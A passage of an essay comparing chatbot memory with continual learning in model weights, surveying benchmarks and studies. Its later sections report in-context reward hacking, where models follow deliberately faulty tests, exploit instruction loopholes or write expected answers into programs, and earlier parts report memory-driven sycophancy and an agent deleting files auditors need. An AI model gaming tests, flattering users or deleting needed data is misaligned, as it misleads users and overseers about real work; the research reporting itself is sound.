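A chatbot with a memory already does much of what Shah called narrow value learning, and does it while people are using it. It can follow a correction in its next reply, much sooner than Composer with its five-hour cycle. If the chatbot learns something wrong, the user can delete that memory without affecting anyone else. A troll who fills a private memory with nonsense mostly makes the chatbot worse for themselves.

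OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in June 2026, describes a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT has gathered from earlier chats that the user likes wildlife photography, sleeps badly without strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. It plans the days accordingly, then asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is already decided. A good policy in an assistance game would likewise infer wishes that the request didn't mention and ask about details that would change the plan. The system also revises old notes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

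Feedback in the context window can be just a number. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and Wang (2025) gave a model a score after each answer, then asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and their scores in context. The answers improved as this record grew, on tasks that included number puzzles, creative writing and competition mathematics. They improved even when the model had produced the scores itself. A model with fixed weights can therefore search for higher reward within a single conversation, which looks a lot like reinforcement learning.

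The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that when he writes essays with a model, its first suggestions are bad. They become good after he has rewritten about four paragraphs, but when the session ends, the model loses what it has learned about his style. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* calls this loss a "Skill Issue", something a user with better tools could fix. A stored style guide with a few sample paragraphs would probably preserve much of what the model learned.

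### What stored text leaves out

A stored correction protects the person who made it, usually only after the agent has made the mistake once. Suppose 20,000 firms have begun to keep old drafts, and each finds out that the agent deletes them by losing one. With memory alone, the firms lose 20,000 drafts in total. If the developer changed the shared weights after the first 500 complaints, the other 19,500 firms would lose none.

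Models also don't always use what they have stored. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT followed remembered preferences 71.3 per cent of the time in 2026, up from 55.3 per cent the year before (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). Despite this large improvement, it still failed to follow them more than a quarter of the time. *MemoryBench* (2025) tested whether memory systems could improve from the comments of simulated users and found that the systems used these comments poorly. More elaborate storage may not help. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving past experience in the context window worked better than systems built to manage memory. The agents often read too much into what had just happened or failed to reuse a lesson on the next task.

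Models also make the opposite mistake and use memories where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of invented memories followed by a question. When the memories were irrelevant, they distorted the median model's answers in 53 per cent of cases. When the question had an objective answer but the memories revealed the user's beliefs, the median model's answers leaned towards those beliefs in 97 per cent of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so ordinary conversations must go wrong far less often.

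*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect using real chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from a student's chats. By the study's measure, the profile made overly agreeable advice 45 per cent more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent more likely from Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

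That difference between models suggests that memory's effect on a chatbot depends on how its developer trained it. A stored note adds information without changing the tendencies the model learned in training. If an agent was rewarded in training for clearing space, a note about drafts may save the drafts, but the agent may still delete old spreadsheets that the auditors also need. OpenAI's stopgap system prompt for GPT-4o had the same limitation.

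### Would a longer context settle it?

In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models will have to learn from use by changing their weights. Patel first gives the case against this. During training, models need vastly more examples than people do, but a company pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how fast a model picks things up within a session, which keeps improving with more reinforcement learning. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If the context window could hold six months of work, the model might become just as useful without changing its weights.

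An agent that reads and writes 500,000 tokens each working day gets through 65 million in six months, or 130 working days. That is more than thirty times the 2 million that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold in its context window. But a good employee doesn't remember every email either, and notes on what mattered would take up much less room.

Patel first replies that a model can't practise everything before release, because some of the most useful information appears only during real work. Copies of an agent can repeat a simulated programming task as often as training requires, but they can't all argue the same court case or run the same election campaign, and the outcome may take months to arrive. Patel also doubts that training on shorter tasks prepares a model to use a very long context well, and sees a hint of this in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models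 can do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on.

Even if long contexts worked perfectly, Patel continues, the lessons would be lost unless they were trained into the weights. Between 30 and 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes on serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model. A context can't keep growing to hold lessons from millions of people. Training compresses those lessons, which also helps the model generalise.

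This argument is persuasive about skills. If one agent discovers how to get a planning application through a particular council's website, every other agent could use the method. The argument is less persuasive about wishes, because much of what people teach an assistant applies only to them. The change in how firms treat drafts is an intermediate case, because each firm could teach its own agent, but every new customer would have to repeat the teaching.

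Staff at Anthropic had been more optimistic about how soon models would learn continually. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Others thought continual learning mattered less. Lambert expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Mowshowitz thought models would transform the world even without it.

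With less than a month of the year left, no developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights learn from everyday use. If that is what Douglas meant, his forecast has not come true. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn this way, and Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

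The forecast looks more accurate under a broader definition of continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey published in August 2026, classifies methods by when a system learns, where it keeps the result and what drives the change, so notes stored outside the weights also count. By that definition, ChatGPT's new memory would be a partial success. Nobody can score Amodei's remark yet because he gave no date. Lambert and Mowshowitz have the stronger case so far, since Patel agrees that models with frozen weights are solving more ambitious problems over longer periods.

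### Notes against training

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as its tasks changed. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and removes entries in a playbook of lessons.

The model first had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. GEPA improved the model's financial answers by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. SDFT, a form of training that pulls the model towards its own earlier answers as it learns, had the best result. It left all three scores at or above their starting level.

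Facts that change needed a different method. The researchers took four monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested the model on facts that had changed between them and on others that had not. GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning learned new facts without this damage, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck often decides whether an answer earns a reward. Feedback from users' hearts and thumbs is more like the rewards in the share-price task than like a corrected date in Wikipedia.

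Notes did help with tasks in an email program where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Training raised the small model's success on the same tasks from zero to 40 per cent, but only to 6.7 per cent on ten-step tasks. Larger models, especially those that reason before answering, might do much better with either method.

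*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test that can generate new questions as the world changes. It covers news, changes to programming tools and the history of a user's preferences. It measures six abilities: remembering new facts, replacing outdated beliefs, working out indirect references, combining new facts with old knowledge, recognising what the model doesn't know, and using a fact when the question gives no hint that it matters. An example of the last is an agent that is told to free disk space and remembers the auditors although nobody has mentioned them. The researchers found systematic failures both in systems that look information up and in systems that train on it, so updating the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a lesson at the right moment.

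### From notes into weights

Notes and training can also work in sequence. In the Microsoft paper *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a model attempts a task, writes notes on the general lessons from what happened, and adds them to its earlier notes. Performance rises for a while, then levels off as the notes fill the context. The researchers then train the model to behave without the notes as it did with them, deploy the new weights, and repeat the process.

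The training penalty is the average, over the tokens the model writes, of

D[π(token | task) ‖ π_start(token | lessons, task)]

where π is the model in training, π_start is a frozen copy that can read the lessons, and D measures how far apart their predictions are. Suppose a game allows two moves, and the copy with the lessons chooses the safe one 90 per cent of the time while the model without them chooses it 50 per cent of the time. D is then 0.51. Once training has raised the 50 per cent to 80, it is only 0.04.

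The researchers tested this on two small puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover. The table shows the percentage of games won in the first round.

| Model and game | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained into weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

Moving the lessons into the weights increased the gain, and later rounds added more. The model still followed unrelated instructions about as well as before. Training on raw records of the Sokoban games instead of summaries achieved almost nothing. Lessons from a larger model also helped the small model less than its own did.

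The method needs no reward model, but it relies on the model's own interpretation of the feedback. In a game, the feedback makes it clear that the player has fallen into a hole, and the rules are the same for everyone. But if a chatbot inferred from its users' thanks that people like to hear their plans praised, the same procedure would train that inference into the weights.

### Feedback loops without training

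A model with fixed weights can still optimize for a faulty signal within a conversation, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, produced it by giving models programming problems after swapping the expected answers of two correct tests, so that no correct program could pass either. After each attempt, the model saw one test it had failed and could revise its program.

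All six models in the experiment got worse with revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving when every test was sound but kept declining when two were faulty. GPT-5 tended to follow a faulty test in one turn and undo the change when a sound one appeared. Most models seldom cheated openly by writing the expected answer into the program. More often they treated their first reading of the problem as mistaken and began to solve a different one. This failure is worrying in an assistant that is supposed to learn what people want from their corrections, because some corrections are wrong.

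Even a fixed model can over-optimise for a score. When one model repeatedly revises its work to raise the grade another model gives it, the grade can keep rising while the quality falls, according to research cited in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

Some of these loops can be broken within the conversation. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models given written instructions with a loophole exploited it 50 to 70 per cent of the time. When they had to criticise their own answer and then rewrite the instructions, the flaw disappeared in over 90 per cent of cases. This works if the model can recognise the loophole. It also lets the model rewrite what the user asked for, so a careful service would show the user the new wording before using it.

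Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how they trained the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming had made their Qwen model much more likely to follow faulty tests, raising the number of cases of reward hacking from 229 to 855. Adding examples with misleading feedback to the training cut the number to 85. Over eight revisions, the success rate of the model trained with these examples rose from 47.7 to 50.5 per cent on problems with faulty tests, whereas without them it fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent. The added examples slightly lowered the model's score on a separate set of problems with sound tests, apparently because they had also made it slower to accept correct feedback.
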